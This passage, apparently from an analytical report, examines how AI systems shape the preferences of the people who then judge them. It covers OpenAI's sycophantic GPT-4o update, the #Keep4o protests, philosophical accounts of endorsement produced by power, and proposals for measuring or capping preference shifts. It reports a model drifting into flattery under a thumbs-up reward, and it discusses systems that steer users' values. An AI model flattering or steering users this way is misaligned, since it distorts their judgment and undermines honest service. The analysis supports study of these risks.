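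The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that included better use of memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. Researchers had already seen training on simulated ratings produce harmful agreement, but this update used ratings from real users.

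Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, though none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

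The company spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore contributed to both the mistake and its correction. The problem had not shown up in ratings from a small test group, but it became clear within days of the full release. A slower change might have drawn fewer complaints, because users would have had more time to get used to the new behavior.

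OpenAI judged the update against its own published rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. Users' approving clicks couldn't change those rules, so the rules served as an independent standard. But OpenAI hadn't turned the rules on sycophancy into a test that could stop a release.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, measuring satisfaction over a longer period should discourage flattery that users tire of, but it could reward flattery that they come to depend on.

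### The protests over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman soon agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to watch how much they used it. Within a week, it was again available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

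*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around it. About 6% did both. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, and Lai argues that this helped turn private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post publicly under a protest hashtag may exaggerate and may not represent other users.

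OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice, though developers could still use it in their own software. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had restored the model only for paying users, so if the 0.1% counts everyone on ChatGPT, the share among paying users was higher. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to build their own versions before the deadline.

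### Whether the users knew best

The protesters may have been right about what was good for them, since they had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its replacement. In one Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. The post received 10,000 upvotes. Other complaints were not about friendship. Users found GPT-5 less creative. Altman also acknowledged that a fault on its first day had made it seem much less capable than it was, according to a post reproduced by Willison. OpenAI later said that the feedback had led it to improve the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

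Users also directed much of their anger at OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, an analysis of about 57,000 posts from the movement, counted 8,548 about experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Users can object to losing a product they paid for without being attached to it.

Another reading is that the protests came from users' attachment to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research about AI companions to interpret them as grief over its loss rather than a reasoned judgment that its replacement was less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The language of many protesters fits this reading. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend," and a Japanese user quoted in *The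 GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning.

If attachment did drive the protests, it helped users reverse OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o, so its effects went beyond ratings. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that training rewarded GPT-4o for making users defend it, so their attachment may have been a side effect of its warmth. The version they defended was probably less flattering than the April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn after a few days.

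The protesters' grief is poor evidence against their judgment, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. Someone whose depression lifted while she was using GPT-4o might be attached to it and also right that it helped her. But her testimony alone can't settle whether it did, because the model may have influenced how she judges it. Independent evidence would include records of her health, sleep and friendships from before and after she began using it, ideally compared with those of similar people who didn't use it. A blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 could at least show whether users preferred the answers or only the familiar name.

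Few people still used GPT-4o by January 2026, but that doesn't show which reading is right either. Users' attachment may have faded once they tried something else, or the newer models may have offered the warmth they had missed. Asking former users now whether GPT-4o was good for them would help, but many would answer after months of using models that OpenAI had adjusted in response to their complaints.

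## Whether people shaped by a system can legitimately endorse it

Even if every former user of GPT-4o said that the model had been good for them, a critic could answer that the model had taught them to say so. The critic's argument has three steps:

1. A person's endorsement justifies a system only if it is evidence of that person's own judgment, or an exercise of it.
2. The system produced the endorsement.
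3. Therefore, the endorsement does not justify the system.

The conclusion also needs the premise that an endorsement can't be the person's own judgment if the system produced it. This premise is the most doubtful part of the argument. A good chess program can teach a beginner to tell good chess programs from bad ones. She would not have approved of the program without its lessons, but she is now a better judge of it than she was at the start.

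People can also be entitled to endorse a system even when their endorsement is not evidence that it is good. The developer treats the 4.5 rating from the woman with the news app as evidence that the app is good, but opening the app instead of a newspaper is her choice to make, whatever formed her taste. If the app were shown to have formed that taste, her rating could be worthless as evidence, but nobody would gain the right to choose her news for her. A company that defends its feed by pointing to how many people choose it confuses their right to choose the feed with evidence that the feed is good.

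Whether a system produced an endorsement is a factual question, and the answer will often be "partly." On X, 42.5% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed prioritized Republican-aligned issues, compared with 37.8% of those who stayed off it. About eight in nine of the switchers who prioritized those issues would therefore probably have done so anyway, but nobody can tell which ones.

### Approval that power has produced

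Philosophers have examined the missing premise mainly in connection with governments. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Bernard Williams (2005) asks what distinguishes a government from a group that simply terrorizes everyone else. He answers that a government must offer each of its subjects a justification that goes beyond its power to coerce them. Their acceptance would normally count in the government's favor, but a government can drill people into accepting its power. Williams therefore adopts the *critical theory principle*, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

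Williams calls the principle sound, but says it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by." His easy case is a hierarchy of race or gender. He considers the stories that defend such hierarchies false or irrelevant, and it is obvious why the people at the top believe them. When the people at the bottom believe them too, the likely reason is the power of those at the top. A popular app is a harder case, since people may like it simply because it is good.

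The principle takes its name from critical theory, a tradition influenced by Marx that studies how people come to accept arrangements that harm them. Raymond Geuss, a philosopher who reconstructed that tradition in 1981, asks whether a belief is "reflectively unacceptable," meaning that the person who holds it would reject it after proper reflection. *Ideal Speech*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, lists three ways to free people from such an illusion. A critic can show them that the belief is false, that they would not accept its origins on reflection, or that they would disavow its consequences. The reviewer finds the last two obscure, but they matter most for a change in taste, because a taste can't be false.

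In *Power*, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2021) argues that power can prevent grievances from arising at all, by shaping what people perceive, believe and want until they accept their place. Anyone who takes the absence of grievances as proof of genuine consensus has ruled out manipulated consensus by definition. A developer who takes a lack of complaints as proof that a feed is harmless makes the same mistake. Looking harder for suppressed complaints would not be enough, because, as Lukes (2012) points out, a theory of power that covers only open conflict and unheard grievances gives no way to tell whether power produced people's agreement.

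Lukes makes a stronger claim than Williams, who only discounts acceptance that power has produced. Lukes says that the people who accept an arrangement may have *real interests* that conflict with it, meaning what they would want if they were able to choose. He treats a claim about someone's real interests as a hypothesis that evidence can support or refute. He also insists that the people under the power must identify these interests themselves, in conditions where that power does not control their choice. The critic's argument only requires discounting a user's approval, which is easier to defend than claiming to know what she really wants.

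Williams wrote about coercive power, which a news app does not have. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) offers a reading of his principle that does not depend on force. On this reading, acceptance produced by power is flawed because the reasoning behind it is circular. People trust their rulers because the rulers trained them to, and they have no independent way to check whether the trust is deserved. A user's reasoning can be circular in the same way if she trusts a chatbot because it told her it was reliable. The principle can then apply to the chatbot as a rule about evidence, even if its developer is not a tyrant.

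Aytac uses this reading to criticize Williams, arguing that power can produce acceptance without dominating the people who accept it. Psychologists have found that people favor their own group even when little defines it. Shared identity may therefore lead citizens to accept a government because of how it treats someone else. Similarly, an online platform could win the loyalty of one party's supporters by hiding the other party's posts. The platform's power would have produced their approval without being used on them. Aytac would say these supporters are reasoning badly but are not dominated, and thinks a theory of legitimate government should not confuse the two. But a developer judging whether the platform is any good should discount their approval either way.

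### Two accounts of autonomy, one reader

The critic also needs an account of what makes a judgment someone's own. A well-known account by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt relies on meta-preferences about which desires should move a person to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that craving, while a willing addict is delighted with it. Frankfurt says the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whether or not he welcomed the craving. But Frankfurt adds that the addict can't claim this will was forced on him, because it is the will he wants.

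As Greenspan explains, Frankfurt in his later essays requires a person to identify with a desire "wholeheartedly," with no conflict remaining among her meta-preferences. This test depends on how a person's desires fit together now, not on how she came to have them.

According to the philosopher John Christman, a preference is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be reasonably clear-headed, and nothing may have disabled her ability to reflect. In later work he asks whether she would feel alienated from the preference if she thought about its history.

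Suppose the woman with the news app knows its stories are thin and wants them anyway. Whether the two accounts agree about her depends on the other facts of her case.

| What else is true of her | Is the taste her own, on Frankfurt's account? | On Christman's? |
|---|---|---|
| She wishes she didn't have it | No | Probably not |
| She is glad to have it, but would be appalled to learn how the app changed her | Yes | No |
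| She is glad, has learned how the app changed her, and after clear thought doesn't mind | Yes | Yes |
| She is glad and doesn't mind, but only because the app also wore down her objection to being steered | Yes | No, though asking her won't reveal it |

Frankfurt's defenders can say that nobody chooses the psychology they start life with, so if outside causes disqualified a preference, nobody would have any preferences of their own. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that people create themselves from nothing. It is less convincing if an app causes both a user's taste and her gladness about having it, because her gladness is then evidence only of how thoroughly the app changed her.

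Christman's account also has difficulties. A pianist who fought every lesson her parents forced on her resisted the process that formed her love of music, yet few people would say that this love isn't hers. Under his later version, it can count as hers, provided that she doesn't feel alienated from it today. But that version also depends on how people would react if they knew how their preferences were formed. They may never learn this, and click logs don't record how they would react if they did.

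Christman's question is more relevant to judging systems than Frankfurt's, which was about freedom and responsibility. Frankfurt may be right that Bob is fully responsible for the conspiracy videos he now shares, but Bob's approval of the site that converted him could still be poor evidence that the site is good.

### When a change of values is legitimate

In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) opens her essay series *The Value Change Problem* by claiming that human values are malleable. Later essays add that some changes in values are legitimate while others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence people's values. If so, developers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones.

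For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are better. She compares three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he comes to appreciate jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz, but a recommender shows them one jazz video after another, and within weeks they are obsessed.

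Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they remain to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but the company chose their order for its own reasons and may have exploited compulsive habits. Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose *The Problem of Self-Creation* examines "self-directed value-acquisition" and asks how a person can be the source of the self they are trying to become.

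This proposal lets a developer check more than user approval, such as whether users can reset the feed and whether the reset works. But a reset doesn't help someone who no longer wants to use it. For example, Bob could stop watching whenever he liked, but the videos have removed his reason to stop.

Ammann sees an equal danger in systems that keep people as they are. A society that stopped people from pursuing new interests would take away an important freedom, and an AI system could do something similar without forbidding anything. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people who express a value as a number attend to what the number measures and overlook the rest. Students who focus on their grade average may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, and so never discover that they care about them.

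AI could make this worse by optimizing the number more effectively. A person who reads job applications sometimes meets an unusual candidate and realizes the company was looking for the wrong thing, but software that scores applications against fixed criteria can't detect that the criteria are wrong. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on a man's existing tastes could likewise keep him from becoming someone like Daniel.

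Ammann posted the essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers raised several objections. One reader argued that people overstate how bad such changes are, since cults keep very few of their recruits and everyone who joins a new social group gradually takes on its values, at first by pretending to hold them. The same reader found problems with other tests. If chemical interference makes a change illegitimate, antidepressants are suspect. If consent makes a change legitimate, it is unclear how to judge the case of someone who agrees to a drug without knowing that it will make them psychotic. These cases show that self-direction can't be the whole test, as Ammann also says, but they don't refute the idea that it matters.

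Another reader proposed that a change could be illegitimate and still acceptable. If a person's present self and a wiser future self would both endorse the change, it might not matter that the person couldn't turn back halfway, just as it can be safer not to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann saw the appeal but doubted that each person has a single wiser self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. She conceded that her approach rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process legitimate for each person.

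A third reader argued that people's deepest values don't change and shouldn't. On this view, only values that serve deeper ones change, and the deepest include values about how the others may change. Every user would then have a fixed standard for judging a system. But the reader admitted that real people are not so coherent and don't reliably know which of their values are deepest, so a developer could not find that standard just by asking them.

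Someone else pointed out that powerful people have long changed others' values for selfish ends, for example by whipping up aggressive nationalism. Ammann agreed, and added that nobody can judge legitimacy from outside history, because past influences have already affected what people value and what they can notice.

### If every preference has a cause

The most common objection to the critic's argument is that parents, schools, friends and advertisers have shaped everyone's preferences. If outside influence is enough to discredit an endorsement, nobody can legitimately endorse anything, including their own upbringing.

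The objection defeats the premise that a judgment can't be someone's own if a system produced it, but not a narrower premise about endorsements that people would have no reason to hold apart from what the system told them or did to them. A pupil who learns long division at school also learns to check her answers, so she doesn't have to take the teacher's word for them. If the same school teaches her that all its rules are fair and gives her no other way to find out, her belief is no better evidence of their fairness than the school's own claim. The school also benefits from her belief, so it has a reason to teach that its rules are fair whether or not they are.

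This distinction does not always give a clear answer. Lukes asks whether rational persuasion is a form of power and answers yes and no, because the persuader causes someone to think what she would not otherwise have thought, yet she accepts the reasons for herself. He says he can't resolve this conflict. A chatbot that argues well for its own usefulness would raise the same difficulty, and the user's best protection would be to check its reasons elsewhere.

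A second, political objection is that if officials or experts may ignore approval because a system produced it, they can ignore anyone who disagrees with them. GPT-4o's defenders would have had good reason to resent being told that their protest was only a symptom of the model's influence. Lukes acknowledges that allowing someone to be overruled now in the name of interests she will recognize later seems to give tyrants a paternalist license. This is why he leaves it to her to identify those interests.

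The critic can answer part of this objection by claiming only that the endorsement should be discounted, not that it counts as opposition. If we can't learn from a user's praise whether a chatbot is good for her, it may still be good for her. She also keeps her right to complain, to vote and to choose what she uses. The same caution should apply to hostility. A newspaper may have taught its readers to despise a platform it competes with, and their disapproval is then no better as evidence than the approval of the platform's users.

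A person still loses some standing when she is told that her view has been recorded but that there are reasons not to learn from it, because this excludes her from the discussion. The exclusion is easier to justify when the reasons apply to a whole body of ratings, such as those a company uses in training, than when someone uses them against one person who is explaining what helped her.

The argument requires judges whose opinion of a system does not depend on that system. They can be as biased as anyone about other things, since no judge is free of all influence. Ng (2025) accepts that critics of an ideology can't stand wholly outside the society they criticize. Drawing on Hegel and Marx, she argues that criticism has to begin within existing practices and still reach beyond them. Lukes asks only for "relative autonomy." An old-fashioned librarian and a teenager who has never opened a news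 app could both judge it, because even if they were wrong about it, the app would not have caused their mistake.

### Learning how an endorsement arose

A natural reply to all three objections is to tell users what happened to them and see whether they still approve. We could show the woman with the news app how it tested headlines on her and gradually stopped offering long investigations. If she kept her rating, it would no longer depend on her ignorance of how it arose. This test allows preferences to have outside causes, and it leaves the decision to her instead of an outside judge.

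Aytac quotes a similar thought from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). If a person learns that the *sole* reason she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it. But she can keep the belief if she finds other good reasons for it.

But the system may also have changed how she reacts to the disclosure. A year of personalized headlines might have left her thinking that everybody manipulates everybody and only a prude would object. We could then tell her how she came to think that, and ask again. But the system might have influenced her next answer too, and every answer after that. A later answer can support an earlier one only if the system hasn't also affected the later answer.

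Asking whether people would still approve of a system after full disclosure is a useful test, though a weaker one if the system may also have changed their capacity to reflect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people whose approval is their own would keep it after disclosure. Among people the system has manipulated, 20% would keep it if their capacity to reflect was intact, and 80% would if the system had changed that too. Continued approval is then evidence that the approval is a person's own if manipulation leaves the capacity to reflect intact, but if it doesn't, the two groups answer alike and the test can't distinguish them.

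| Share of manipulated users whose reflection the system also changed | If she keeps her approval, odds that it is her own | If she withdraws it, odds that the system manipulated her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Half | 1.6 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The odds assume equal numbers of manipulated and unmanipulated users. In the middle row, withdrawal is the more informative answer, because a system that had changed how people reflect would have made them less likely to withdraw. In the bottom row, neither answer is informative, and only evidence from outside the user's own reflection could help show whether she was manipulated.

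Disclosure can also mislead. People tend to recoil from a view when they hear an unflattering story about where it came from, even when the view is right. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, a warning about ChatGPT's bias made people more resistant to a correction. A rival could exploit this by giving users a true but sinister account of a good product. The woman therefore needs time to look for other reasons for her opinion before deciding whether to give it up.

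We can also stop the regress by judging the system on a concern it had no opportunity to influence. If an app's user still cares whether the mayor took a bribe, and her old newspaper reported it while the app did not, she can judge the app by that failure, however it has changed her attitude toward manipulation. This works only if she has some concerns that the app hasn't influenced. People who get their news, companionship and advice from one system may have few such concerns left.

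### Voters who set the rules for the system that informs them

When a country decides how to regulate feeds and chatbots, the same circularity occurs on a larger scale. Platforms influence what voters know and care about, and voters choose the government that writes the rules for platforms. If voters choose light regulation, the platforms can claim the public's consent. Unlike a customer's rating, that consent also binds people who never use the platforms.

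Elections may not correct the problem, even though politicians need votes and so have reason to take up complaints. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied politics in New Haven and concluded that practically any dissatisfied group would find someone to speak for it. Lukes objects that Dahl looked only at groups that had succeeded. He adds that politicians also anticipate what powerful institutions will tolerate, and may never raise a proposal that would offend them. A platform could avoid political challenge if its users had no complaint and candidates who relied on it for publicity preferred not to suggest one.

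Even a small influence can decide a close vote. Suppose a referendum on stricter rules for feeds fails, and 30% of voters use a particular feed. If that feed raised opposition among its users by *d* percentage points, it raised opposition among all voters by 0.3 × *d* points. The table shows how large *d* must be for the feed to have changed the outcome.

| Share voting against stricter rules | Shift among users needed to change the outcome |
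|---|---|
| 50.5% | More than 1.7 points |
| 52% | More than 6.7 points |
| 55% | More than 16.7 points |
| 60% | More than 33.3 points |

X's algorithm moved some political opinions by about 5 points in seven weeks, which would be enough to change the result in only the closest of these votes. But those opinions were about policy and current news, and nobody has measured how years of exposure affect views about regulating the platform itself. A wide margin still gives some reassurance, because the platform's influence would have to be implausibly large to explain it.

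Rain, a gaffe or a newspaper's front page can also decide a close vote, and we don't usually call the result illegitimate. A platform's influence on a vote about its own rules is more troubling because the platform is a party to the decision. But a newspaper whose owner campaigns against a press law can be a party too, and democracies have long tolerated that. The difference may be one of degree, since readers can all see the same front page and argue about it, while a personalized feed shows each voter something different.

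Nobody could repair such a result by discounting the votes of people the feed had influenced. If it moved 5 voters in 100, nobody could identify them, not even the voters themselves, and a government that tried would threaten democracy far more than the feed. Aytac also argues that politics always involves group loyalty, strong feeling and too little time to think, so a theory that requires citizens to reason well before their consent counts could imply that almost every government is illegitimate. A better question is whether the campaign gave voters a fair chance to hear the case against the platform.

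Open debate could help provide that chance, because citizens don't all use the same systems. People who never use a feed, or who use a different one, can notice what its users miss. Williams says liberals recognize a right to free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether those in power are meeting the demand for justification. Lukes likewise gives democratic participation as one way people can identify their interests independently of the power over them.

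How much this helps depends on how different people's exposure is. Suppose that each citizen's judgment of a platform contains an error with variance σ², and that any two citizens' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average judgment of *n* citizens then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If citizens' errors are uncorrelated, the average of 10,000 citizens' judgments typically has an error only 1% as large as one citizen's. If a shared feed raises the correlation between any two citizens' errors to just 0.1, the average's typical error is about 32% as large as one citizen's, and adding another million citizens barely reduces it. A large turnout therefore can't correct a bias that most voters share.

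Debate can do better than this average, since one person with a good argument may change a million minds. But the others have to hear the argument and be able to recognize that it is good. The chair of a town meeting decides who speaks, but can hand over to someone else when the meeting discusses the chair's own powers. A platform that hosts a debate about its own regulation still ranks the speakers. It could rank them fairly, but voters who read the debate there would struggle to tell. Arguments in workplaces, on doorsteps and in rival media matter more in this case than in most others, because the platform doesn't choose who is heard there.

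A country could also write the rules before a new kind of system reaches most voters. The system would have affected their judgment the least at that point, but they would also know the least about living with it and might forbid something their children would have good reason to value. Rules that were hard to change could block the legitimate changes that Ammann wants to protect. If the rules were easy to change, voters could reconsider them ten years later with a much better understanding of the system, but it would have had ten years to influence them.

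## Ways to detect or limit a shift without trusting the changed judgment

Anyone who writes rules for feeds and chatbots needs evidence of harm that doesn't depend on users' approval. Researchers have proposed several ways to get this evidence, and several ways to prevent systems from changing people. Each relies on a standard other than the user's present opinion, and most can fail if the system influences that standard too.

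### Comparing users with people who never started

The most direct evidence would come from a randomized experiment that starts before anyone has used the system. Researchers would give the system to half the participants and later ask everyone the same questions. The other half's answers provide an estimate of what preferences would have been without the system, so comparing the groups can reveal whether the system shifted preferences, but not whether the shift was bad.

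The second group is necessary because people change their answers anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people, with no AI advising them, chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, based on features such as the patients' number of children and years on the waiting list. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 choices within about two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these about 6% to 20% of the time, most often when the choice was hard. Some of this was surely noise, but the researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

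Suppose 16% of a chatbot's users change their answer to a moral question within two weeks, and 13% of non-users do too. The chatbot then explains only about 3 percentage points of the change, though a critic with no control group might blame it for all 16. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so even a fairly large study could miss the effect.

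Researchers have to assign people to use a system or go without it before any of them first use it, because existing users may already have changed for good, as with X's algorithm. Comparing users with people who chose to stay away doesn't solve the problem, since whatever kept those people away may also explain why their views differ.

Even with a well-chosen control group, an experiment can underestimate a chatbot's effect, because users influence the people around them. In the simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each person's values are influenced by friends and by the person's own circumstances, equally by default. Suppose a chatbot has moved all of a woman's friends by 10 points, but she has never used it. Under these assumptions, she would move 5 points, so an experiment that compared her with her friends would detect only half of the 10-point effect. If only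 one friend in five used the chatbot, she would move a little over 1 point. These figures only illustrate the problem, because the strength of each influence is a setting in the simulation.

Researchers can reduce the spillover by assigning whole schools or towns instead of individuals. This makes the experiment much less precise, because 40 towns provide only 40 independent comparisons, however many people live in them. Assigning whole groups also can't remove effects that reach everyone, such as newspapers across the country rewriting headlines to suit a feed.

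### Measuring a company's power to change its users

A regulator will seldom be able to run such an experiment, but may still be able to estimate how much a company *could* change people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

P = the maximum, over all f in F, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of changes the company could make to its algorithm. The data point z(u) describes user u under the current algorithm, z_f(u) describes the same user if the company made change f, and dist is the distance between the two. E is the average over random outcomes. A company's *performative power* is the largest average distance it could move its users' data points with any available change, including changes it has never made.

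For example, z could be the number of minutes a viewer spends on radical videos. If a change to the algorithm added 10 minutes for two viewers and removed 10 for a third, average viewing would rise by only 3.3 minutes, but the average distance would be 10. The measure can therefore detect a system that pushes people in opposite directions.

The effect of any one change gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2015 study of search advertising in which moving an ad from the second position to the first gained 0.0048 clicks per showing, about 21% of the second position's click rate. The search company's power over clicks is therefore at least 0.0048. The calculation requires no knowledge of the company's aims or its market, but it assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what anyone else clicks on.

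A click on the top ad is weak evidence of what someone wants. For the measure to capture power over preferences, z would have to be something like the choices people make away from the platform. Estimating how those choices would change may require the kind of experiment the regulator couldn't run. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, describes two uses for the measure: judging in advance whether a platform could plausibly cause a specific change, and estimating afterward what its conduct caused.

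Hardt and colleagues also prove that a company with little performative power can't do much better than predict people as they are, while a company with a lot of it may gain by steering them. In one of their models, competition between two companies with interchangeable services reduces the power of both to zero. Competition policy may not protect a viewer who hasn't noticed his tastes changing, however, because he has no reason to leave for a rival. The people in the model change deliberately to get a better result from the company, like a video maker who shortens her videos to rank higher.

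Hardt and colleagues propose using performative power to flag markets that deserve investigation, though high performative power is not itself harmful. Ammann applies the measure to value change in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, another essay in her series. In a reply, one of the researchers who developed the idea of safe shifts objected that the measure covers what a company can do in a single step, whereas values change over many steps.

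### Capping how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran propose limits that apply over many steps. Like the safe-shift method, theirs compares a person's preferences with how they would have developed under some baseline. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

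Kanwal and Tran describe δ as the largest shift allowed in a single step, but their formula limits the whole distance from the baseline at each moment. The two limits lead to very different results. Suppose a man's interest in conspiracy videos, on a scale from 0 to 100, would stay at 20 without the system. The table shows what happens if δ limits only each day's step and the system always takes the largest step allowed.

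| Largest step per day | Distance from baseline after 30 days | After 365 days | Sum of the daily distances over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3.65 | 668 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 18.25 | 3,340 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 36.5 | 6,680 |

With a limit of 0.1 points a day, the man's interest still rises from 20 to 56.5 in a year without the system ever breaking the rule, and he would hardly notice any one day's change.

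The cumulative limit, B, is meant to prevent this. If B is 1,000, a system that moves the man the full 0.1 points every day can continue for 140 days, when he will be 14 points from his baseline. On day 141 it breaks the limit even if it moves him no further, because the existing gap adds another 14 to the sum. To stay within 1,000 for the whole year at a steady pace, it could move him only about 0.015 points a day, or 5.5 points in all.

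If δ instead limits the total distance, as in the formula, tiny steps can't add up to more than δ. But a limit of 10 points would let the system move the man all 10 overnight, so a developer who also wanted change to be slow would need a separate limit on speed.

A drawback of B is that it counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, so a 1-point change that lasts 1,000 days uses as much of the allowance as a 50-point change that lasts 20 days. A lasting new love of astronomy would eventually use up any fixed allowance, even if the person was delighted with the change. The formula also compares averages, so it could miss polarization if a developer applied it to a whole audience. A system that moved half its users 30 points to the left and the other half 30 points to the right would score zero by this formula and 30 by the measure of Hardt and colleagues.

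Kanwal and Tran leave open the values of δ and B and the choice of baseline. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable for someone already heading toward addiction or violence, whom a good system might need to change. Converted Bob would easily pass another of their criteria, which requires his approval at the end. Their knowledge criterion requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow on average. It is more independent because evidence settles what counts as an error, but it doesn't cover moral disagreement.

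*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* raises the opposite worry, that systems will hold people back. In its model, the values that best suit people's circumstances shift over time, and people follow with a delay. Each person has an assistant that pulls them toward its record of what they valued in the past. If circumstances change at a steady rate, users end up behind by

(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps,

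where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast people adapt by themselves. With the default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, people without an assistant are 20 steps behind. An assistant with a pull of 0.1 doubles the delay to 40 steps, and one with a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120.

People in the model use their assistant less when its record no longer matches their values. But in the long run, the size of that mismatch doesn't depend on the strength of the pull, so a stronger pull leaves users further behind without reducing their use of the assistant. The modelers call this a *trust trap*. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, people with strongly anchored assistants remained badly adapted but kept using them heavily, so continued use is as misleading here as a high rating.

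Faster updating shortens the delay. If λ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, a user whose assistant has a pull of 0.1 ends up 24 steps behind, close to the 20 steps for someone without an assistant. But delay counts as harm in this model because the modelers decided which values suit each moment. If a society were becoming crueler, an assistant that slowed its users' adaptation might benefit them.

The warning also applies to some caps more than others. Suppose a woman's interest in politics would have risen from 20 to 40 without her assistant, and the assistant keeps it at 20. Under Kanwal and Tran's formula, her baseline is 40, so she is 20 points away from it, and a tight cap would forbid holding her back as well as pushing her. The danger arises when a developer uses her first recorded preferences as the baseline, which is tempting because they are much easier to obtain than a forecast of how she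 would have changed.

### Removing the incentive

Caps require someone to decide how much change is too much. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) avoid that decision in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by trying to ensure that a system gains nothing from changing people. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by changing it on purpose. Users' preferences are one example.

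Ordinary training gives a system credit for everything that follows from its actions. A *path-specific objective* leaves out whatever the system gains by influencing a delicate part of its environment, such as the preferences used to judge it. To calculate this objective, the developer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, which makes pushing pointless, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route, because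 it adapts to changes in the delicate part even though it has no reason to cause them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. They tried three ways of estimating how those interests would otherwise have developed, including a comparison with random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more drift.

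Some drift was built into that site's rules, and even random recommendations caused it. Path-specific objectives are safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that a system is unlikely to damage it by accident. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions, but that this could fail if the posts a user finds most interesting are the ones that radicalize them. If the shift on X was a similar by-product of competition for attention, path-specific objectives would not have prevented it.

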